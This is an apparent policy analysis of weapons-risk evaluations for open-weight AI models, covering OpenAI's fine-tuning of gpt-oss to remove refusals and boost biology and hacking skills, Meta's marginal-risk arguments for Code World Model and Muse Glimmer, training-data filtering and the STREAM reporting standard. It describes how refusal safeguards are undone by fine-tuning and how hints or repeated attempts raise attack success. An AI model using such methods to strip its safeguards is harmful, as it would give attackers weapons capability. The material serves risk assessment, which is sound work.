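OpenAI used four main biology tests. Gryphon Free Response contains the long questions that the released model refused, which cover every stage from the idea for a biological threat to its release. Another test has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work or by knowing others in the field. In the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the model has to correct published protocols. In TroubleshootingBench, it has to do the same with 52 protocols that scientists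 had used themselves and that are not online.

| Test | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss and experts | Altered gpt-oss and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20% | above | below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | below | one point above |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | below | below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | below | below |

The altered model was therefore better at writing about biology than at finding out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI noticed this weakness early and created extra training material to correct it, but the model still fell short of the experts. This attempt to correct the weakness makes the result more convincing than a low score from a model nobody had tried to improve.

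The expert baselines are calculated differently. The 80% for tacit knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers, which is a demanding standard. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model in the comparison did better than that. The 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench is an 80th-percentile score. On tacit knowledge, gpt-oss was "below experts" only against the 80% baseline, but on ProtocolQA it was also below the median expert, who scored 42%.

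The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, usually by a small margin. It was about as good as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon Free Response the differences were within the margin of error. Its lead was statistically significant only on TroubleshootingBench, where the unaltered gpt-oss also had a significant lead.

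SecureBio ran four of its own tests, including the virology and human-pathogen tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3, and roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio also set the model design tasks and questioned it by hand. OpenAI reports in the model card that SecureBio found it less reliable than o3, with less depth, across the whole range of tasks. The model card also puts o3 ahead on tacit knowledge, whereas Wallace and colleagues put the altered gpt-oss one point ahead. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version and the model card covers the final one, which may explain the difference. In either case, the altered model was close to o3 in biology.

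### Results in cybersecurity

Retraining achieved much less in cybersecurity. The altered copy did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. The altered copy also scored 3 points lower than o3. None of the models could complete an attack in any of five simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues report some success when the models received hints, while OpenAI says in the model card that hints did not help.

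Removing refusals could not raise the cyber scores, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Web access didn't help much either, because the altered model didn't try to search in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. It failed mostly because it waited for slow commands, used its tools incorrectly and gave up on promising approaches, which are problems that have little to do with hacking.

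An attacker could run the model repeatedly. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They think that many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching published code for weaknesses, but would probably deter an attacker who wanted to remain unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered models did not reach "High" in either field. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but not the decision to release (METR, 2025).

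### How close the estimate is to the true worst case

The conclusion looks sound for cybersecurity, because the models were far from completing even the easier simulated attacks. The margin in biology was much smaller. In July 2025, a month before the release of gpt-oss, OpenAI had decided to treat a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. In practice, OpenAI's threshold therefore lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, and the altered gpt-oss was already close to o3. A modest improvement might have changed its rating.

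Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have missed such an improvement. Their training sets were small and left out some skills, and the software that let the model use tools was simple. They also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. Many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, so an adversary might gain more by training the model on extra documents. Fine-tuning is only one way to alter a model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe others, such as merging models, and warn that testing every combination of method, settings and data is impractical.

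The study therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. An adversary with these resources could do at least this well, and one with better methods could do better. But there are reasons to think that the gap between the study's results and the worst case was small in 2025. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before release, so there was probably less capability left to bring out. Letting several copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve its biology scores, and none of the additional methods in cybersecurity added more than four points.

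The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness. OpenAI found ways around those models' refusals but did not retrain them as it had retrained gpt-oss, and most of them had no web access. Their scores therefore understate what an adversary could get them to do. Wallace and colleagues argue that most of these differences favoured gpt-oss, so they can be more confident in the comparison when another model scored higher. That is a good argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available, but it has no bearing on whether the altered gpt-oss was dangerous in itself.

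### Removing knowledge before training

Fine-tuning can easily undo a model's refusals, but teaching the model a subject it never learned is much harder. Developers can therefore try to remove dangerous material from the training data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an older model's filter for CBRN material and also cut several biology datasets by about half.

Cutting biology data from gpt-oss had no visible effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. They removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but the two scored about the same.

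O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had much more success with filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), where it greatly reduced their models' knowledge of biological threats. The effect survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the weights. Safeguards that developers add after the main training are much weaker. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, report that attackers have often undone these safeguards within dozens of steps, and that the best have withstood only several hundred steps in tests by outsiders.

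The two findings are compatible. A fact that appears in many documents is likely to remain after half the dataset is removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject itself, and lost many harmless documents too. OpenAI's comparison tests the effect of halving the data, so it shows little about how well the CBRN filter worked. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend on how a developer does it, and complain that model reports often omit how much data the developer removed.

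If a developer filters the training data well, the choice of adversary matters even more. Thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an adversary with millions to spend could afford them. Finding the material the developer removed might be harder, and Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how much of an obstacle this is. OpenAI did not add the filtered documents back to the training data, and acknowledges that doing so might have made gpt-oss more capable.

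A filtered model may also be able to look up information that was removed from its training data. One of the models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about biological threats when it was given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Testing such a model without documents or web access could therefore underestimate what it can do, even after thorough fine-tuning. OpenAI avoided this mistake by training the copy of its model used for biology tests to search the web.

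### Later releases

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues examined the reports on ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, counting downloads up to October. Only the report on gpt-oss included tests of an altered model. The others, including those on DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, did not mention any. Casper and colleagues point out that the developers of these models may have run such tests without reporting them.

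Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, has repeated the step. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned variants of two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, because it does not regard refusals as a lasting safeguard. It also had outside organisations test the models, including FAR.AI for CBRN and cyber abilities. The company reports that they found no ability that would meaningfully raise the risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This comparison does not show how dangerous an altered Inkling would be in absolute terms.

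Other developers give only a rating. The model card for Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, an open-weight model from August 2026, rates its chemical and biological risk at the lowest of the company's three levels. Such a rating is much more reassuring if the developer has tested an altered copy, but the rating alone doesn't show whether it has. Z.ai may report more in future, because it helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which treats worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open release.

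Later evidence mostly supports OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss itself. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices did not clearly benefit from leading closed models released at about the same time as o3. An altered gpt-oss was roughly as good as o3 in biology, so it probably would not have helped novices much more.

But the 2025 estimate is a poor guide to what a hostile user could do now, because they would start with a stronger model. All the open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison outperformed experts on the human-pathogen test. Newer models have also overcome many of the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss in cybersecurity, as GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox suggest.

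OpenAI could clear gpt-oss by comparing the altered model with a closed one that it had already judged to be below "High". Developers of the strongest open-weight models may no longer be able to do this. James Zhang recounts that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources develop weapons of mass destruction. If open-weight models trail closed ones by three to seven months in this field too, some had reached a similar level by September. An altered copy of such a model could be weaker than the best closed models and still be above the threshold.

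## Added risk compared with models already available

A developer that can't show its model is harmless may still be able to show that releasing it adds little risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a framework for this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. At the time, they found only weak evidence of added risk for several kinds of misuse, but expected this to change as models improved.

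Developers now often compare a new model with other AI models instead of with web search. For an open-weight release, the argument usually runs as follows:

1. Models with comparable abilities are already public, and nobody can recall them.
2. An attacker could use those models as easily as the new one.
3. The new model is no better than they are, or only slightly better.
4. Releasing it therefore adds little risk.

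A model can add little risk compared with models already available and still be unsafe, because every model in the comparison could help someone make a weapon. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers still favour this comparison. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody can reliably estimate a model's total risk, but a tester can easily give two models the same questions.

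### Meta's case for Code World Model

Meta relied on this argument when it released Code World Model, its open-weight model for programming. Meta's site lists the safety report under 24 September 2025, though one copy is dated 11 May 2026. The earlier date matters because the report compares the model with "the current AI ecosystem", which meant the open-weight models of summer 2025. Meta chose Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, its own Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the comparison.

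The table gives Meta's main results as percentages. The Hack The Box row shows the average share of steps completed. The exploitation challenges are a private set of 12 in which the model must write a working attack on a program.

| Test | Code World Model | Lowest of the three others | Highest of the three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 25.0 | 17.5 | 27.5 |
| Hack The Box, steps | 41.0 | 41.9 | 54.2 |
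| Exploitation challenges | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 63.6 | 61.4 | 70.5 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 64.6 | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 32.7 | 38.5 | 47.4 |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 31.2 | 33.2 | 48.1 |
| VCT (virology), text only | 23.8 | 25.7 | 40.7 |
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Meta's private protocol test | 43.6 | 46.0 | 51.0 |

Code World Model did not get the best score on any of these tests, and none of the four models fully compromised a Hack The Box machine. Meta concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk, and rated the model "moderate" under its policy.

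The comparison supports the first half of that conclusion quite well. Any errors in testing probably made Code World Model look relatively stronger. Meta tried six instructions for it on several biology tests and used the one that worked best. Meanwhile, gpt-oss refused 3% to 4% of the questions in one of Meta's private biology tests and held back on some hacking challenges.

The rating is harder to justify. Code World Model scored about as well as human experts on the molecular biology, virology and human-pathogen tests. A developer claiming that such a model was safe would have to explain why expert-level answers to these questions were not dangerous, perhaps by pointing to the laboratory skills a novice would still lack. Meta didn't have to explain this, only to show that other models answered just as well. The evidence on chemical weapons is weak even as a comparison, because the only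 chemistry test was the multiple-choice one from WMDP, which leaves out sensitive information.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of comparison models. OpenAI had released gpt-oss only the month before, and it scored highest on four of the biology tests in the table. Without it, Code World Model would have come first on BioLP-Bench, joint first on Cybench, and within four points of the leader on virology. If Meta had finished testing the same model two months earlier, the result could have been less reassuring.

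Meta tested the models as released and did no adversarial fine-tuning, which it says it intends to explore in future. Removing refusals would hardly have changed Code World Model's scores, because it almost never refused, but teaching it more biology might have. According to the model's page on Hugging Face, Meta's *Code World Model (CWM)*, the training focused on code, so the model may lack factual knowledge in other fields. An attacker could supply some of that knowledge by retraining the model, and could start from earlier versions that Meta also published. OpenAI had already tried hard to improve gpt-oss in biology, so outsiders know roughly how capable it can become in that field. Nobody has published the same information about Code World Model, and a model that starts out weaker in biology could gain more from retraining.

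### Equal scores and equal access

A small model that scores the same as a large one gives the same ability to many more people, because it needs less hardware. Code World Model and Qwen3-Coder each solved ten of the 40 Cybench challenges, but Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion. Users often compress models to four bits per parameter, which can reduce their accuracy somewhat. At that size, Code World Model's weights take up 16 gigabytes and fit on a powerful home computer, while Qwen3-Coder's take up 240 gigabytes and require several data-centre chips.

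In this case the difference was modest, because gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre chip and did better on most of the tests. But small models have improved quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives Meta's 30-billion-parameter model 35 points on a general index of ability, compared with 36 for Kimi K2.5, which is many times larger. Comparing scores alone would suggest that releasing the smaller model changed nothing.

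An attacker can rent the hardware for a large model at a few dollars per chip-hour, so cost is a weak barrier. A smaller model is cheaper to retrain, but the more important difference may be that it can run privately on a home computer. A rental company has payment records and can close an account, whereas nobody monitors a computer at home.

Williams and colleagues argue that misuse risk stays the same only if attackers also know about the dangerous model that is already available and can easily switch to it. They consider both conditions questionable. A well-known company's model, for example, might reach people who had never heard of an equally capable one from a small laboratory. Williams and colleagues were writing about developers who weaken their safeguards because a competitor's are weaker, but the conditions also apply to open releases.

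They think it even less likely that a second model gives no extra help to someone who already has the first. Models have different strengths, and an attacker can use them together. Someone planning a biological attack could ask gpt-oss about the laboratory work and use Code World Model for the programming. Meta tested each model separately, so its tests can't detect this.

One of their objections is much weaker for open-weight models. Developers of closed models often can't measure a competitor's abilities and have to rely on its published claims, but Meta could download the other three models and run them itself, with the same basic tools and time limits in the hacking tests.

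Whether the models in the comparison are open matters because a closed model's developer can ban users and withdraw the model. The definition by Kapoor and colleagues allows comparison with closed models too. But if the only model as capable as a new open-weight one is closed, the release gives attackers that level of ability without supervision for the first time.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and developers accept that a new model adds little risk if it scores no more than three points above the best one available. Six developers then release models in turn, each two points better than the last:

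| Release | Score | Above the previous best | Above the original 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 44% | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 46% | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 48% | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 52% | 2 | 12 |

Every release passes, and the baseline rises by twelve points. Compared with the original 40%, the second release would have failed. A developer can also get a model that is six points better through the test by first releasing two intermediate versions. *Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the website LessWrong, makes this objection and adds that the number of developers matters, because ten companies that each add 1% to the risk in a month raise the total by about 10%.

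The steps may be too small to measure. On the human-pathogen test, gpt-oss scored 48.1% with a margin of error of 8.8 points. If the errors were independent, another model with the same margin would need to score about 12 points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the two models question by question would lower that threshold somewhat. Even so, a single release could account for most of the increase in the table, and a developer who asks only whether the model is "significantly better" than its rivals could miss it.

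Meta applied a stricter rule to Code World Model, which had to be at or below the level of the other models. If every developer followed that rule, the baseline could never rise, but one developer who doesn't follow it can raise the baseline for everyone else. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, because the least responsible developer sets the standard for the industry. By June 2026, according to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall. A developer repeating Meta's comparison that summer could have cleared a far more capable model than Code World Model.

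Fixing the baseline at an earlier date would prevent this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline set at an earlier date, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which they used. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a developer must not justify releasing an open-weight model by comparing it with the developer's own previous release.

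Over time, a fixed baseline would lead developers to withhold models that add no risk, because the same ability is already on thousands of computers. A developer could easily publish both a comparison with current models, which estimates the effect of one release, and a comparison with 2023, which shows how much all the releases together have changed the risk.

Developers also need to decide how much added risk counts as small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours using marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a 5% increase in risk over the best available model is more serious the more dangerous that model already is.

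### When nobody tested the baseline

Two of the three models Meta used for comparison, Llama 4 and Qwen3-Coder, came with little public evidence about their weapons risks. Özcan and colleagues write that Alibaba and DeepSeek released models about as capable as gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable evaluations. They call OpenAI's comparison with existing models "a moving target".

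The missing tests are less of a problem for estimating how much risk a release adds. An attacker can use Llama 4 whether or not Meta tested it properly, and Meta measured Llama 4's abilities when it ran the comparison. The missing tests do matter for estimating the total risk. If each developer shows only that its model is no worse than the previous one, the whole industry may be assuming that the risk is acceptable, unless someone showed this for the first model.

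Code World Model's chain of comparisons does lead back to such a judgement, which OpenAI made by comparing an altered gpt-oss with o3. Code World Model scored lower than gpt-oss on all the biology tests in the table, which is probably a better reason to think it safe than its similarity to Llama 4. This comparison is still incomplete without adversarial fine-tuning, and it depends on OpenAI having been right to rate o3 below "High".

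Meta's earlier policy, as Williams and colleagues quote it, called a model "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this meant that no model could be critical once an equally capable one was public, however dangerous both were. Meta's 2026 wording, "substantially contribute", avoids this problem because several models can contribute at once. Under that wording, a comparison with available models, like the one for Code World Model, would no longer be enough by itself.

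Meta may still rely on comparisons in practice. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that before openly releasing versions of its new models, Meta wanted to ensure they didn't add new levels of safety risk. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that the company announced plans in August to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. If that model is better than every open-weight model already available when it comes out, Meta will have to defend the release on grounds other than a comparison with them.

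Tse and colleagues accept that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere. But they don't think a comparison on the day of release can show how much harm will follow, because users may fine-tune the model later and better reasoning makes misuse more practical. They recommend deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. They would reserve the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, for open releases that exceed the best closed models. However, an open model well below that level could still be more dangerous than any other model whose use nobody can monitor.

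### What refusing a release would achieve

One reply to these objections is that withholding one model does not remove the others. If Meta had not released Code World Model, an attacker could still have downloaded gpt-oss, which was better at biology. This reply is correct about a single release when a comparable model is already public and just as easy to use. In that case, withholding the model would deprive researchers of a useful model and protect almost nobody.

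But if attackers gain little from a new model because they already have similar ones, hospitals and programmers gain little too. A developer who discounts the risk in this way should explain what the new model offers that the old ones don't. Saying that it lets more people use AI isn't enough, because the old models already do that. Meta had a more specific answer for Code World Model, which it designed for research on how models can predict what a program will do.

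Every developer can also give this reply, and it fails when their decisions affect each other. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has been in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness that all of them helped cause. A government that can set a rule for all developers has a different choice from a developer acting alone, so it should accept the reply less readily. However, its rules may not reach developers in other countries, whose models would remain available.

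Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to weigh the deaths an open release might cause against those it might prevent. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, he guessed it would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism. This is an expected value, an average of possible outcomes weighted by probability. A one-in-15,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 30 million people, his figure for COVID-19 deaths, would give the same number. He thought the estimate would be higher if OpenAI had been the only developer releasing such models, or if the others had always been at least as careful as OpenAI.

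Greenblatt nevertheless considered the release beneficial on balance and tentatively supported it, though he was reluctant to endorse it because of the loss of life. He thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems will eventually take control from humans. He also thinks open-weight models reduce this danger by helping outside researchers study AI safety and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He found OpenAI's evidence that gpt-oss was not much better than other open-weight models fairly strong. But he thought the total risk from models at that level mattered more for avoiding a race to the bottom, and he saw a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as "High".

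These are one commentator's estimates, and he did not show how he arrived at the 2,000. A reader who thought gpt-oss much less capable than its scores suggested put the risk at next to zero. Someone with laboratory experience argued that existing tests measure too little of the manual skill involved for anyone to know how large the risk is. The benefits are at least as uncertain. One reader pointed out that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with small ones, which a developer could release without publishing its strongest model. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices gained no clear advantage from AI, which is a reason to lower the estimate of deaths. But neither a trial with 153 people nor a comparison of test scores could detect a change of one in 15,000 in the chance of a pandemic, or even a much larger one.

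## Describing a test and reporting its results

A developer that has tested a model for weapons risks may publish one sentence saying so, a complete account of the tests, or something in between. The table divides this range into five levels.

| Level | What the developer publishes | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A statement that it tested the model | Someone looked at the risk |
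| Description | The type of test | Whether the test suited the risk |
| Verdict | A conclusion, such as "moderate or lower" risk | What the developer decided |
| Scores | Results, with a baseline such as experts or other models | Roughly how capable the model is |
| Full account | Enough about methods and reasoning for an expert to judge the verdict | Whether the verdict follows from the tests |

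A developer can skip a level, for example by giving a verdict without describing any test. It can also publish scores for biology but only a verdict for cyberattacks, so each weapon type needs its own entry.

Scores are much more useful than a verdict because a verdict depends on the developer's own thresholds, which differ between companies and change over time. But scores can mislead a reader who doesn't know how the developer got them. For example, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on long biology questions, and OpenAI explained that it had refused to answer them. Without that explanation, the score would suggest that the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

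### The STREAM standard

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets out what a full account should contain. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test relates to, which results would confirm or exclude that danger, and an example question with an answer.
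- **Test construction:** the number and format of the questions, the scoring rule, and how the developer checked the marking. If people or an AI model graded the answers, the developer should say how well the graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and what the testers did to bring out its full ability.
- **Performance:** typical results, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
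- **Baseline:** who the human experts were, how the developer recruited them and how they did. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.
- **Interpretation:** how the results support the conclusion, what would have overturned it, how well models will probably do in the near future, and any notable disagreement. The developer should also say how long its staff had to interpret the results before release.

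The time allowed for interpreting results is easy to overlook, but staff who receive them the day before a launch can hardly act on them, however good the tests were.

STREAM's criteria cover only how a test is reported, so a poor test can meet all of them. But readers of a full account can see that the test is poor. Reflection AI, for instance, described its planning trial in enough detail for readers to notice that the trial had no group working without AI.

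Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the public report, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. A developer with dangerous test questions can still publish much more than its overall conclusion.

General transparency indices are less useful here. The best known, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies on many kinds of disclosure, including their training data and how people use their models, so a company could score well overall without publishing any results on weapons.

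### Gaps in three detailed reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on three closed models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Two of the researchers usually assessed each test independently, and all three settled disagreements together. They then invited the companies to object. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The companies could not have followed it, because their reports came out first.

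Some of the criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Across all the reports, 16 of these were met at least partly, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven. Reporting on individual tests met considerably fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological threats. The count was 11 of 23 for Anthropic's best-documented test and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's.

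None of the companies gave an example question, fully described how they elicited the model's abilities, or said what result would have proved their conclusion wrong. The last omission is probably the most serious, because a developer that hasn't said in advance which result would count as dangerous can explain away almost any score.

Even a small choice in a test's format can change what readers conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of VCT, SecureBio's virology test, in a format with a single correct answer. The equal scores suggested that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio later tested both models in its harder all-or-nothing format, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, but readers would have needed to know that two models could score the same in that format even if one was better.

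A missing baseline can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved on them but not whether it performed well. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One weakness of their comparison is that the virologists took a harder version of VCT than the model did.

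Anthropic reported results from a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recalling facts. One example question, with the sensitive parts removed, would have made this clear and kept the rest of the test private.

These three reports show roughly the best practice of spring 2025. Reed and colleagues note that some other companies had published no report on their leading models, or too little about chemistry and biology for a useful comparison.

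### Meta's reporting from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta has released both open-weight and closed models since 2025, and its reporting has ranged across most of the five levels. The model card for Llama 4, an open-weight model from April 2025, gives only a thin description of its weapons testing. It mentions expert-designed tests for CBRNE weapons but gives no results.

Meta published scores for Llama 4 Maverick after releasing the model's weights. It may have used different tests before the release, so these scores don't show what it knew at the time.

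Meta published much more about Muse Spark, a closed model. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long. Meta rated the model "high" in chemistry and biology without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them. Muse Spark scored far above the expert baselines on the troubleshooting tests, but Meta considered these scores hard to interpret, because nobody knows what score on a harmless test would show that a model could help a real attacker.

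Meta therefore worked with the AI company Faculty on a more direct set of 44 tasks, called High-Risk Bottlenecks. Each task concerns an obstacle that would normally stop or delay an attacker. The chemical tasks range from synthesis to formulation, and the biological ones from acquiring an agent to releasing it. The operational tasks cover the rest of an attack, such as planning and avoiding detection. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called a model "possibly enabling" on a task if its answers earned an average of at least 50% of the points, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70%.

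The table shows the number of tasks on which each model was at least "possibly enabling". Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training, and left out tasks that the weakest open-weight model refused.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 10 of 15 | 8 of 16 | 12 of 13 |
| Open-weight model A | 8 of 15 | 9 of 16 | 12 of 13 |
| Open-weight model B | 0 of 15 | 4 of 16 | 8 of 13 |
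| Open-weight model C | 0 of 13 | 4 of 14 | 2 of 6 |

Model A's result is arguably the most important in the report. Meta rated Muse Spark "high" largely because of its results on these tasks, and model A, which anyone could already download, did about as well on them. Meta doesn't name model A and says only that it was close to the best open-weight models of the time, so outsiders can't check what its developer had published about its risks.

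Meta explained its method in enough detail for readers to find several weaknesses. Model A graded all the answers, including its own, and AI graders can favour their own work, so its lead of one task in biology means little. Meta treats the results as a lower bound because the models had no internet access or other tools. However, the experts had listed mistakes that would make an answer fail outright, but disagreed about how to define them. Meta left these mistakes out of the published results, so an answer containing one could still count as "enabling".

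The report also gives two different scores for Muse Spark on the biological tasks, 53% in the text and 50% in the table. A score of 53% is impossible with 16 tasks, so the text is presumably wrong. The error hardly matters, but nobody could have noticed it if Meta had published only a rating.

A second group of consultants reviewed some of the tasks and answers, and agreed that Muse Spark could lower barriers for attackers. Meta summarises their feedback in its own words, which is weaker than the signed statement that STREAM recommends. Even so, Meta gives a nearly full account of the bottleneck tests without publishing the questions.

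Meta continued to report on its closed models. It published a document on Muse Spark Contemplating in June 2026, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the next version.

### Scores and verdicts in one model card

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, in August 2026 with a much shorter document. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, gives scores for biology and chemistry but only verdicts for cyberattacks and the bottleneck tests.

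The table puts some of the scores beside Meta's figures for other models and for human experts. All numbers are percentages.

| Test | Human experts | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 33 | 41.5 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 41.2 |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 31 | 52.3 | 59.6 | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| VCT (virology) | 22 | 37.0 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 26.1 |
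| WMDP, chemistry | not given | 75.2 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 77.1 |

The card compares Muse Glimmer with two models of its own size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and with one larger model, Kimi K3. Meta concludes that Muse Glimmer is about as capable as others in its size class and "strictly" less capable than larger open-weight models, and so unlikely to enable new threats. But Muse Glimmer beat Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model, by clear margins on VCT and HPCT, so Meta's statement is true of the best large models but not of all those already available.

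The card's results table doesn't include human experts' scores, and neither does Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader who sees Muse Glimmer's 37.0% next to Kimi K3's 48.0% will probably think Muse Glimmer is mediocre at virology, although virologists scored about 22%. For its methods, Meta refers readers to the Muse Spark report, which includes expert baselines, but few people who download a model will read a second document that long.

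Kimi K3, an open-weight model, beat Muse Spark on two of the four tests in the table, which shows that a small model can look safe compared with Kimi K3 without being safe. These scores alone don't show that Meta would rate Kimi K3 "high", because Meta also relied on the bottleneck tests.

For cyberattacks, Meta "inferred" a rating of "moderate or lower" for Muse Glimmer because it is broadly weaker than Muse Spark, which has the same rating. This argument is reasonable but limited. Muse Spark solved 70% of isolated hacking challenges but completed none of ten attacks on networks of several machines. Meta says it based Muse Spark's rating only on capability. A rating that relied on filters or account bans would have been useless for an open-weight model.

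But the inference has two gaps. Difficulty with long sequences of steps limited Muse Spark in the network attacks, but Meta built Muse Glimmer to carry out long tasks with software tools, so it could handle such sequences better despite being weaker in general. The second gap is more serious. Meta did not test what someone could achieve by fine-tuning Muse Spark, because it assumed that users had no access to the weights. Users of Muse Glimmer do have access, so Muse Spark's results are weak evidence of what a fine-tuned Muse Glimmer could do.

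Meta ran the bottleneck tests on Muse Glimmer, but the card gives only the rating, again "moderate or lower". Less than four months earlier, Meta had published the number of tasks Muse Spark passed. Publishing the same numbers for Muse Glimmer would have revealed nothing more about the tasks. Without those numbers, a reader can't tell whether the model failed nearly every chemical task, like model B, or came just short of "high". Meta didn't set a fixed number of tasks as the boundary for Muse Spark either, so the rating doesn't imply a maximum score.

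Meta's policy required none of this. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model falls outside the company's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, and Meta assessed it "as a matter of prudence". Whether Meta promises a preparedness report therefore depends on how capable a model is relative to its other models, even though a small open-weight model may be easier to misuse unnoticed than a large closed one.

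### The open release of Muse Spark

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 15 October 2026 under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end desktop computers.
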